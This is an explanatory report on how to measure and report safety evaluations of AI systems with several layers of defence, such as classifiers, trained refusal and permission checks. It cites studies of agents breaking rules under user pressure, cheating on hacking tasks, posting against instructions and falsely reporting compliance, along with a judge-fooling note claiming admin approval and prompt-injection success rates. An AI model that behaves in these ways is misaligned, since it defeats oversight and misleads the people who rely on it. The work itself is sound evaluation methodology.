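# How to report AI safety evaluations of systems with several layers of defence

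## The layers of a protected AI system and what its safety figures count

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI system produces harmful results, or how much effort someone needs to get a harmful result out of it. The system under test is usually a model with other components around it, as in a chatbot or a coding agent (a model that can also run programs, send messages and change files). Each component that can prevent a harmful result is a layer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers typically use several complementary layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, the others can still prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff, who can then step in.

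Layers make a system safer but make its test results harder to interpret. When a developer sends a thousand harmful requests to the finished product, counts the ones that get a harmful response, and publishes a figure such as "98% safe", that figure measures the combined effect of all the layers.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an assistant with e-mail access to write a message that appears to come from a bank's fraud department and links to a fake login page, and to send it to two hundred addresses.

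An input classifier, which papers also call a guard or guardrail, checks the request first. It is a separate model that reads the user's message (in some products also uploaded images) and judges whether it is harmful. The system can then block a flagged request or respond more mildly. In the set-up of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of which part of a system produces its refusals, a block replaces the answer with a fixed refusal text, and the main model never receives the request. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, also tries letting the request through with a cautionary instruction attached. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that model's classifiers can either refuse a flagged request or hand it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who counts only refusals will miss these handovers.

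If the classifier passes the request, the model receives it together with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the conversation. Here the instructions might forbid writing in another organisation's name. A system prompt cannot block anything itself, because it relies on the model to follow it, and the model may not. Instructions can also be added during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that detect signs of spam or malware and trigger extra text in the system prompt to steer the answer.

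The model then reads the instructions, the conversation and any documents or tool results. Its layer of defence is trained refusal, a tendency to decline requests like this one. The model can decline, comply, or do something in between, such as explaining how to recognise a fake fraud notice.

If the model complies, an output classifier reads the draft before the user sees it and can block it. A classifier that reads only the draft can miss harm that is clear only from the user's input. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example of an answer about how to use food flavourings, which looks harmless unless one knows that the user had set up "food flavourings" as code for chemical reagents. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the output in the context of the input.

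The model also issues a command to send the mail, and a permission check can act on that command. The check is ordinary software that looks at the command (the name of the tool, the list of recipients) and applies a fixed rule, for instance that no message goes to more than ten outside addresses without a person's approval. The rule takes no account of what the message means, so it would hold back a harmless newsletter and let the fraudulent message go to nine victims. But within that narrow scope it gives the same result however thoroughly someone has manipulated the model, which is roughly what enforcement means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, the safety document for a coding model, makes a similar distinction. It lists safety training as a "model-level" measure, and it lists configurable network access and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted environment, as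 "product-level" measures.

Permission checks also matter because a harmless request can lead to a harmful result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes safeguards against both deliberate misuse and unauthorised actions that a model takes during otherwise legitimate work. In the second case, the user's message contains nothing harmful for an input classifier to detect.

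Account monitoring is the last layer and covers many conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that look like violations only in aggregate; it can warn an account holder or close the account. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports a faster version for requests that sexualise children. ChatGPT removes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police. By the time monitoring detects the fraud, the two hundred e-mails may already have been sent, so it mostly prevents the next batch. A test that sends each request from a new account will not measure this layer.

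Developers can also put different layers around the same model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A safety figure therefore applies to a model with a particular set of layers, and "the model is 98% safe" is incomplete unless those layers are specified.

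### Three kinds of result and what each one counts

Published safety figures come mostly from three sorts of exercise, and their percentages do not share a denominator.

A policy test runs a fixed set of prompts and scores each response against the developer's written usage policy. The result is a pass rate, the share of test cases without a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several such tests. OpenAI built the main set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It ran this set "without system-level safeguards", so the pass rate describes the model and not the product. However, OpenAI tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place, so the pass rates in the card do not all seem to cover the same layers.

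From here on, "policy" means a usage policy, a document that people and judges interpret and that stops nothing by itself. Engineers also use the word for a rule that software runs, such as a network policy that cuts an agent off from the internet. This report uses "permission check" for that kind of rule.

In a red-team exercise, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. Adaptive attackers change their approach in response to the defences they meet. Results are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have produced a harmful result. When a classifier screens the model's inputs, *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts an attack as successful only if the classifier allows the input *and* the model's response is harmful. It also reports the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, whatever the model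 then does.

Evaluations differ widely in what they count as one attack. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into what a model reads) at about 50% when attackers have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 7%, and a developer could truthfully report either number. Some exercises produce no rate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This result counts only attacks that work on all eight questions, so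 an attack that worked on five would not change it.

The two exercises overlap somewhat. OpenAI's card also has a "static" jailbreak test, a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get round refusal training. The prompts come from red-teaming, but the test works like a policy test because nobody searches for new attacks while it runs.

A classifier measurement covers how well the classifier separates harmful items from harmless ones, not how the model answers. The unit is one prompt, response or image with a known label. The measurement gives two rates with different denominators. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Neither means much without the other, because a classifier that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*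 (Karne, 2026) holds the false-positive rate constant by setting every classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts, and then compares recall.

Some figures only resemble these measures. The 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a share of all production traffic, harmful and harmless together, so it is close to a false-positive rate but not the same. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for protecting small language models, reports 88.0% for its safety checks and counts an interaction as blocked if either the input check or the output check stopped it. As the paper cautions, this number reflects both checks combined. A figure can therefore merge layers even when it doesn't cover the whole product.

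Pass rates and attack success rates also depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful or as a refusal. Anthropic has its own models grade the responses and adds human review. For its image generator, OpenAI takes the consensus of ten judgements per image (*ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, 2026). *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, compared two judges from different model families. They agreed closely on how often models refuse harmless requests but differed substantially on how often models comply with harmful ones. Attack success rates measure compliance with harmful requests, so rates from different judges can't safely be compared.

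### Two systems that are both 98% safe

An invented example shows what a merged figure can conceal. Two systems, A and B, receive the same 1,000 harmful requests. Each system's only defences are an input classifier and a model with trained refusals.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 900 | 100 |
| Requests that reach the model | 100 | 900 |
| Model refuses | 80 | 880 |
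| Harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful answers if the classifier stops working (estimate) | about 200 | about 22 |

The attack success rate is the share of requests that pass the classifier multiplied by the share of those that the model answers. It is 2% in both cases, which is 10% times 20% for A and 90% times 2.2% for B.

If the classifier in each system stops working, because of a software fault or because someone has found a phrasing it does not recognise, each model receives all 1,000 requests. At the same rates as before, A's model gives about 200 harmful answers (20%) and B's gives about 22 (2.2%). If the trained refusals fail instead and the classifiers work as before, A answers 100 harmful requests and B answers 900. Which system is safer therefore depends on which layer fails.

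The estimates of 200 and 22 assume that each model would refuse the requests its classifier used to block at the same rate as it refused the others. There is good reason to doubt this, because classifiers and models may well react to the same signs of harm. If they do, the blocked requests are disproportionately ones the model would have refused anyway. Karne measured this with seven monitors and 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings. Every monitor was more likely to catch a request the model refused than one it answered, by factors from 1.1 to 6.4.

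Those factors change the example a lot. If A's classifier catches refusable requests 1.1 times as often as answerable ones, the same counts imply that about 116 harmful answers get out when it fails, not 200. At a factor of 6.4 the number is about 23, close to B's, which stays between 20 and 22 across this range of factors. A's number could also be higher than 200. A developer might train the classifier specifically on requests that the model is known to get wrong, and then A's model might answer most of what the classifier had been blocking. Without any assumption, the counts in the table only place A between 20 and 920 harmful answers, and B between 20 and 120. Narrowing those ranges requires running the model with the classifier off.

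Real products can have nearly the same overall safety figure even when their models produce forbidden content at different rates. OpenAI tested two modes of its image generator on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and 99.1% of outputs were safe in one mode and 99.2% in the other. OpenAI also published a breakdown, which shows how the modes differed. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the generated images violated policy, and the classifiers caught nearly all of them. In the "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, only 6.7% of the generated images violated policy.

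A reader who sees only the total cannot tell which layer stopped the requests. The reader also cannot tell whether anything would have stopped the model if it had tried to carry out the requests it declined (80 in system A, 880 in system B).

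## Discouraged behaviour and enforced behaviour

Whether anything would stop a model that attempted a forbidden action depends on whether the system enforces the ban or merely discourages the behaviour.

A behaviour is *discouraged* if training or instructions make it less likely but the model can still do it. A behaviour is *enforced*, meaning that the ban on it is enforced, if a component outside the model prevents it within a stated scope, whatever the model outputs.

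Testers can measure how often a model still does something it has been discouraged from doing, but the rate depends on the prompts they use. The claim that a ban is enforced covers every possible output, including outputs that the model has never produced and probably never will. Testers can examine this claim on paper by imagining the model replaced with a program that always issues the most harmful command available. If the harm still couldn't happen, something outside the model enforces the ban; otherwise, the ban relies on the model.

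The scope states which actions the claim covers. The developer of the earlier e-mail assistant can claim that its permission check enforces a limit of ten outside recipients on any unapproved message sent through the mail tool. The developer can't claim that the system enforces a ban on fraud, because the layers meant to detect fraud can all misclassify it.

### The reference monitor

The idea of enforcement is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them might be hostile and able to run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a *reference monitor* that would stand between those programs and everything they could access. Whenever a program tries to read a file or use a device, the monitor checks whether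 the program's user has permission for that kind of access.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof, and the system must invoke it on every access. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

An AI agent's permission check can fail these requirements in ordinary ways. The agent may have write access to the file that lists its approved recipients. It may be able to send mail from a command line, bypassing the mail tool. Or the check may be another language model with billions of parameters, which nobody can test completely.

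Anderson's example of failure was a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and the hardware did not enforce this limit while most of the operating system ran. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to analyse completely.

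### Which rules software can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. Its "policies" are exact rules about what a program may do, so they are closer to permission checks than to usage policies. The monitor observes the program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break the rule. It has no information about the program's later steps or about what the program would have done under other circumstances.

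This limits the rules considerably. Whether a run of the program obeys the rule must depend on that run alone. Any violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later may undo it. In symbols, write ok(σ) if the run σ obeys the rule. If ok(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then ok(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ. And if ok(σ) is false, ok must already be false for some finite beginning of σ. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*, a term that isn't specific to AI. Each requires that some definite bad thing never happens.

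A monitor can enforce the rule "Send no message after reading a file" by tracking only whether the program has read a file yet. It cannot enforce "Don't leak the contents of the file", because whether a message leaks anything depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run. Engineers can enforce the first rule as a substitute for the second, but like many enforceable bans, it is cruder than the ban people wanted and blocks many harmless messages.

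Monitors are also poor at making a system act. In Schneider's example of an online shop, a monitor can keep the seller from doing anything else after a customer pays, but it can't make the seller deliver. A chatbot developer who wants every user in crisis to get a helpline number has the same difficulty. Even if software could recognise the crisis reliably, it could only hold back replies that lack the number, which doesn't help the user.

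Finally, the monitor must be able to stop the step in question. Schneider shows that no monitor can enforce "nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds", because it cannot stop time. Similarly, software that reads a log of e-mails after they have gone out cannot stop them from being sent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to AI agents that call tools. Ray's example is an assistant for e-mail and payments that must not e-mail personal information to unapproved recipients, transfer more than a set amount to anyone in a day, or send anything after the user revokes its access. A gate checks each tool call before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or replace it. Ray requires the gate to prevent every violation without interfering with any sequence of actions that obeys the rules.

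He proves that a gate with a fixed procedure can meet both demands exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell acceptable sequences of actions from unacceptable ones. To enforce the payment limit, such a gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, adds the amount of the proposed transfer, and blocks the transfer if the new total is over the limit. No gate can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because nobody can take a payment back once it has gone out, and blocking it would interfere with the runs in which the confirmation would have come.

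The theorem assumes that the facts the gate relies on are correct. That is reasonable for an amount or a recipient, and for a date if the clock is trustworthy, but not for "contains personal information", which in Ray's example only a fallible judge can decide.

### Outside the model and by a fixed rule

People often confuse whether a component is outside the model with whether it applies a fixed rule or makes a statistical judgement.

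| | Fixed rule | Statistical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the model | Permission check, sandbox | Classifier |
| Inside the model | None: the model has to interpret even a rigid instruction | Trained refusal, following of instructions |

The classifier does not enforce the rule "no harmful answer reaches the user", though developers may count its blocks as enforcement because it is outside the model and does block answers. Whether it blocks a harmful answer depends on how the model words that answer, so the rule does not hold "whatever the model outputs", as the definition requires. Ordinary software can enforce a different rule, "no answer with a classifier score above 0.5 reaches the user", but harmful answers that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.5 or below can still get through.

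A judge's small error rate adds up over repeated attempts. Ray gives the chance that at least one violation gets through as 1 − (1 − β)^H, where H is the number of violations an agent attempts and β is the share the judge misses, assuming the misses are independent. With a miss rate of 1% and 50 attempts, that chance is about 39%. A fixed rule with correct facts lets none through, regardless of the number of attempts.

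Ray gives a method for setting a judge's threshold that mathematically guarantees its misses stay below a target on average. The guarantee holds only if the violations in use resemble those in the calibration set, and a judge can satisfy it by blocking everything. When Ray applied the method to 23 judges with a target of 5%, all of them ended up blocking everything. He had only 35 violations for calibration and split them in half, so this result may reflect the sample as much as the judges. In a more worrying experiment, Ray added one short, fixed note to the text that the judges read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges he tested. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can add such a note, because the violations no longer resemble those in the calibration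 set.

So being outside the model isn't enough to make a safeguard enforcement. But Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that enforcing limits on an agent's actions does require a safeguard outside the model. A command to delete user account 7731 contains no harmful text, but it is harmful if the user never authorised the agent to delete accounts. The model's input usually doesn't show what the user authorised. A check that holds a record of the user's permissions can compare the command with that record.

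Their position paper reports no new measurements, and its conclusion that training can't produce safe actions looks too strong. Ray tested judges on 123 pairs of tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from a trusted user in one and from the output of a tool in the other. One model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1%, little better than guessing. Some models can evidently use information about authority when they are given it, but they still sometimes make mistakes, so their judgement does not amount to enforcement.

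### From "no violations" to "enforced"

Developers rarely state in full the argument that leads from a clean test to a claim of enforcement. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Testers sent the system n prompts that invited the forbidden behaviour.
2. None of the responses contained it.
3. If nothing outside the model prevented the behaviour, at least one response would very probably have contained it.
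4. So something outside the model prevents it.

The testers saw no misbehaviour, but they only assumed that the model would have misbehaved without the enforcement mechanism. That may be a fair assumption for a badly trained model, but a well-trained model would produce nearly the same result without the mechanism.

How strongly a test with no failures favours enforcement over discouragement depends on the failure rate under discouragement. Suppose a model does a discouraged behaviour in 0.1% of the cases where a prompt invites it. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in 520 prompts is 0.999^520, or 59%. If something enforces a ban on the behaviour, the chance is 100%. A clean result is therefore only 1/0.59, or about 1.7, times as likely under enforcement as under discouragement. Someone who initially thought the two equally probable should now put the probability of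 enforcement at 63%.

| Failure rate if merely discouraged | Chance that 520 prompts produce no violation | Factor in favour of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 186 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.05 |

The result can look much stronger to someone who expects less of the model. The factor would be 521 for someone who began by thinking every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, but nobody who has used a current model would think it as likely to fail half the time as hardly ever. A longer test also raises the factor, though a clean result on a test of any length is unsurprising if the failure rate is low enough.

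A more basic problem with using this test as evidence about a permission check is that the check, if there is one, probably never ran. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 520 prompts produce on average about half an attempt at the forbidden behaviour. To learn anything about the check, evaluators need to count attempts separately from effects.

Anderson made a similar point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers in his day. He wrote that no known team had failed so far, but that if one did, one could say only that "the security state of the system is unknown". That principle may be slightly too harsh, since a failed attack by competent people is some evidence that breaking in is difficult. But it is much weaker evidence of which component makes it difficult.

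### What written rules achieve

Instructions are the layer most easily mistaken for enforcement, because they often sound like it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, with an environmental regulation in the system prompt. The assistant had to choose one of five vendors. The two with the required certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the three without it charged around $3,000 and delivered faster. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the prompt's information about fines. Across all combinations, the worst model chose a certified vendor in 43.5% of trials and the best in 89.5%.

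Those figures overstate how often the models broke a rule, because in one of the three wordings the regulation was explicitly not mandatory and the company could use any vendor. The results for the plain command ("now requires...") are easier to interpret. When the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. With an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine added to the prompt, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so they are rough, but drops of that size are hard to attribute to chance.

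Gemini 3 Flash would have received a perfect score if the evaluator had tested only the plain command. Purchasing software that rejects orders to uncertified vendors would also have scored perfectly, and would still have done so after someone mentioned the fine.

Okamoto and colleagues also tested pressure from the user. With a neutrally worded rule and a small fine, a plea about an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asks restored 100% compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

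Firmer wording can still help a good deal, although even successful discouragement can leave some attempts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to cheat. The models tried on 33.0% of tasks without any instruction against cheating, 18.6% with an ordinary instruction, and 8.5% with a severe one.

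The same thing happens outside experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had posted to public GitHub, a site where programmers share code, against its instructions. The post went through, so at that moment posting was discouraged but the ban was not enforced, whatever other restrictions the model was under.

It can also be unclear whether the instruction is preventing the model from misbehaving. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studied agents whose long-term memory contained both an outdated company rule that allowed a harmful action, such as deleting audit logs, and the replacement rule that forbade it. On the two memory systems that returned both rules, the agents took the harmful action in 43.1% of trials.

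In five of the nine scenarios, the system prompt also explicitly prohibited the harmful action. The agents took it in 12.9% of those trials. Most of these cases came from one scenario about deleting backups, and excluding that scenario the rate was 4.6%. In the four scenarios without a prohibition, the agents took the harmful action in 81.0% of trials, or 86.7% excluding the scenario in which the memory contained a direct order to the agent.

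Shen and colleagues don't credit the prohibition with the difference. They point out that the rate was lowest for actions that a model would recognise as harmful anyway (0.6% for waiving a security check, and zero for deleting the logs), and they attribute those low rates to the models' trained refusals. This is plausible, but they never ran the same scenario with and without the prohibition, so their data can't settle the cause, and a developer would have no sound basis for reporting the 4.6% as the effect of the written rule.

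A software filter that removed outdated rules before the agent read them reduced the harmful actions to 0 of 1,620. The filter enforces only that records marked as outdated don't reach the agent, which could still choose the harmful action. It also works only if the memory system has marked the record and shows the mark. When the researchers gave a memory system called Zep the two rules as ordinary text, it didn't show its marks, so the filter couldn't remove the outdated rule, and agents took the harmful action in 364 of 810 trials.

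### Hard cases

If a model refuses a certain request 999,999 times in a million, complying is still only discouraged, because nothing would stop the model in the remaining case. The system's safety therefore depends on the model continuing to refuse.

A permission check with a gap is harder to classify. The e-mail assistant's check allows at most ten outside addresses per message, but the fraudster could still reach the intended two hundred by sending twenty messages. The check therefore enforces a limit on each message but not on mass mailing. A running total, as in Ray's payment rule, would close that gap, but there may be others, for instance if the assistant can also send calendar invitations containing text. Schneider warns that a program may be able to send messages by several routes, some hard to find, and that the rule has to include them all. It is safer to describe a check's scope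 by the calls it inspects ("calls to the mail tool") than by the activity it is meant to control ("sending mail").

Suppose the design documents say that an agent runs in a sandbox without internet access, but somebody has left a connection open. The ban on internet access is not enforced, because the definition concerns what the running system prevents, not what its designers intended. The mistake may go unnoticed for a long time if the agent has no reason to go online. In a real comparison, Shen and colleagues ran one memory system, mem0, twice on the same data, with a single setting changed so that it no longer withheld outdated rules. Out of 81 combinations of scenario and model, 39 switched from safe to unsafe. A tester who tried only the other 42 could have concluded that the protection was on.

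### Whether a high enough pass rate is as good

One might object that if a model misbehaves once in ten million requests, it matters little in practice whether a separate component would have caught the misbehaviour.

Permission checks have bugs too. If an engineer is 99% sure that a check works, then by their own estimate there is a 1% chance that it stops nothing. If the check were the only defence, relying on it could be riskier than relying on a model known to refuse 99.99% of the time. Trained refusal also covers a very wide range of harm that nobody knows how to write a fixed rule for.

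But the objection holds only if the failure rate is known and constant. A pass rate applies only to the prompts used to measure it, and adding one remark about a fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 100% to 34%. Attackers also look for inputs on which the model fails. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it, and its success rate may be far higher than one in ten million. The developer also has to measure the rate again whenever the model changes, and a test of a few hundred prompts is far too small to establish a rate that low.

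If a permission check is as small as Anderson wanted, an engineer can read it, test it directly with forbidden commands and fix any faults. The result doesn't depend on which model issues the commands, so it still holds if the model changes, as long as the tools and the route to them stay the same.

A check is worth having, even behind an excellent model, when a fixed rule can express the limit and the damage may be permanent, as with moving money or deleting backups. There is usually no such rule for fraudulent or abusive text, so a developer can only report how often the model and the classifiers handle it correctly.

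## Tests that tell a blocked attempt from an avoided one

If the e-mail assistant never sends a mass mailing in testing, the ten-recipient check may have blocked every attempt or may never have run. To find out which, a tester has to check in each run whether the model attempted the prohibited action and whether the action took effect.

| | No prohibited effect | Prohibited effect |
|---|---|---|
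| No attempt on record | Avoided | Logging fault |
| Attempt on record | Blocked, or failed for another reason | Attempt took effect |

The attempt rate is the share of runs in the bottom row, and the effect rate is the share in the right-hand column. A pass rate is the share in the left-hand column, so it combines avoided and blocked actions. A run with several attempts belongs in the right-hand column if any of them took effect.

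The top right cell should be empty. If it isn't, the log is incomplete, perhaps because the assistant sent the mail from a command line and the log covered only the mail tool. The measured attempt rate is then too low by an unknown amount.

### One pass rate from two causes

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, ran the same simulated office tasks under six sets of rules and safeguards, with 384 runs each. In every run, a model plans work on a restricted file that belongs to one organisation, Alpha. It can give the file to a specialist inside Alpha or to a better one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or an authorised clean-up. Using the outside specialist is always worth 10 points, while using the inside one is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2. Asking for approval first earns 9, so the model never has to break the rule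 to score well. Ordinary software carries out the model's choices and determines whether a transfer broke the rule, so the results don't depend on a judge.

Without any rule, 46 of the 384 runs (12.0%) ended in a prohibited transfer. One safeguard was a "constitution", a detailed written rule in the prompt that nothing enforced. Two others were permission checks, which X calls guards. The *local guard* checked the file's current label. The *provenance guard* checked its original restriction and any approval or authorised clean-up since then.

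| Safeguard | Avoided | Attempted, but no effect | Took effect | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 384 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Provenance guard | 333 | 51 | 0 | 100% |
| Local guard | 338 | 24 | 22 | 94.3% |

The local guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 runs, but 8 of those runs still ended in a violation. The other 24 are the runs counted in the table.

The constitution and the provenance guard have the same pass rate, but under the provenance guard the models attempted a prohibited transfer in 13.3% of runs, about as often as with no rule. If that guard had failed, dozens of files could have gone to Beta. The constitution only discouraged the transfer, so nothing would have stopped a model that attempted it. X also calculates that zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

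The constitution explained the restriction at length. The models under the guards got a shorter notice, which said they could choose another action after a denial, so they had little to lose by trying. Because of these differences, X compares whole packages, and these numbers don't show that written rules influence models better than guards do.

### Logging proposed actions before the check

A log that begins after the check contains only the commands the check allowed. To count attempts, the software has to record each command when the model issues it, then the check's verdict, and then any change in the mailbox or database.

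The agent's own account can't replace these tests. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by persistent agents, researchers read the agents' final reports after confirmed violations. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 cases, and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10 cases.

A tool's reply can also be misleading. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu (2026) built test cases in which a harmful action returns a success message, and others in which an action goes through but the reply is lost. They measured effects with a separate observer that compared the system's state before and after each action.

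The number of violations a test finds also depends on which effect it counts as a violation. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents keep to the permitted scope of a task. A program marks a violation when the agent hands in a secret string that it could obtain only by breaking the rules. A judge found 331 violating runs that the program had missed. In 46 of them, the agent had obtained the string but never handed it in.

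An attempt can fail even when the safeguard lets it through. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model reviewed the calls of an airline-booking agent before they ran. The reviewer wrongly approved a payment that exceeded the balance of a gift card, and a booking on a flight that did not exist. The booking system rejected both, and the benchmark gave both tasks full marks. A log of which component stopped each call would have revealed the reviewer's mistakes.

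The "avoided" cell can also include runs where the model failed at the task, since a model that never finds the mail tool won't misuse it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) addresses this by splitting runs without a violation into those that completed the task and those that were "clean but not correct".

Robot tests use a different pair of rates. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot 300 unsafe instructions, disguised by five kinds of attack. The *bypass rate* is the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the *hazard rate* is the share in which the harm happens in the simulator. With GPT-4o as the robot's planner, the hazard rate was 47.7% without a guardrail. With a guardrail called AgentSpec, the hazard rate was 35.6% and the bypass rate was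 80.5%. The bypass rate is higher because it includes runs in which the planner refuses or the robot fails at the task. When the planner refuses, a guardrail that inspects actions has nothing to stop, so the run counts as a bypass even though no unsafe action was attempted.

RoboGuard's figures are harder to explain. Its bypass rate was 82.1%, so by definition it intervened in only 17.9% of runs. Even if every intervention had prevented a harm, the hazard rate should have fallen only to about 30%, but it fell to 23.9%. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again, but that is itself an intervention, which they may not have counted. A log of what the planner proposed each time would resolve this. RoboSafe had the lowest rates, 7.2% and 5.8%, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions.

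### Switching one layer off

To find out what a layer contributes, a tester can disable it in a simulated environment and rerun the same cases. Everything else has to stay the same, including the prompt, the tools and the scoring.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) does this for an airline-booking agent. Both versions of the agent run through the same program and differ only in whether the checks are present. The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the booking system that has no checks. The researchers first remove rejected calls from the record, because the replay could otherwise carry out an action that a check had blocked.

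*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into permission checks, reports a similar comparison. Violations fell from 188 in 456 simulated conversations without the checks to 40 in another 456 with them. The paper also counts the changes the agents made and concludes that the agents had not simply done less.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses nearly this design. Its simulated bank allows at most $1,000 per transfer and forbids splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. One version of the bank blocks prohibited transfers, a second records them and lets them through, and a third gives the model the same prompts but no tools. Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools its attempt rate was 82% and its effect rate was 41% on tasks that needed some arithmetic first.

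Yu and colleagues conclude that the bank's safeguards suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts, but their figures don't show this. The 82% attempt rate comes from the bank that blocks attempts, while the 41% effect rate comes from the bank that blocks nothing. If the model had behaved the same way in both, the effect rate in the permissive bank should also have been near 82%.

The model should have behaved the same way at first in both the blocking and the permissive bank, since the researchers turned off random sampling and say they showed it identical information. But in their example, a request to move $2,000, the model tried to send the whole sum in the blocking bank and made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive one, so something other than the block evidently differed. The paper also gives the number of runs behind these rates as 50 in one place and 100 in another. The result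 is still a reason not to rely on text-only tests, at least for an older model like this one, but the difference between 82% and 41% is not the share of attempts that the bank blocked.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared written instructions with a run-time checkpoint, software that can stop a tool call if information or the user's confirmation is missing. Seven models handled 120 hazardous requests, such as paying a bonus to "Sarah" at a company with two Sarahs, and 24 safe requests that supplied the missing detail or approval. The safety rate is the share of hazardous requests that ended in a block, a question or a warning.

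| Condition | Safety rate across models | Safe requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 50.8–80.0% | 25.0–91.7% |
| Instructions only | 63.3–83.3% | 4.2–83.3% |
| Instructions and checkpoint | 87.5–90.8% | 75.0–91.7% |

The checkpoint gave every model its highest safety rate, but the researchers also changed the prompt and the grading, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the checkpoint itself. They added a line to the prompt telling the model not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That line alone might explain much of GPT-4o's rise from 1 to 22 completed safe requests out of 24. A language model judged the final answers in the first two conditions, while grading in the third relied on the checkpoint's error messages where there were any.

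The safety rate combines avoided and blocked actions, so a model that stops to ask a question counts the same as software that blocks a call. It also includes warnings that the checkpoint issues *after* an action when it can't confirm the result.

No model scored above 91%, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this ceiling to requests that the models refused themselves before reaching the checkpoint. But refusing a hazardous request should count as safe, so either the grading missed some refusals or some of the remaining cases were hazardous actions that went ahead. Counting attempts and effects would show which.

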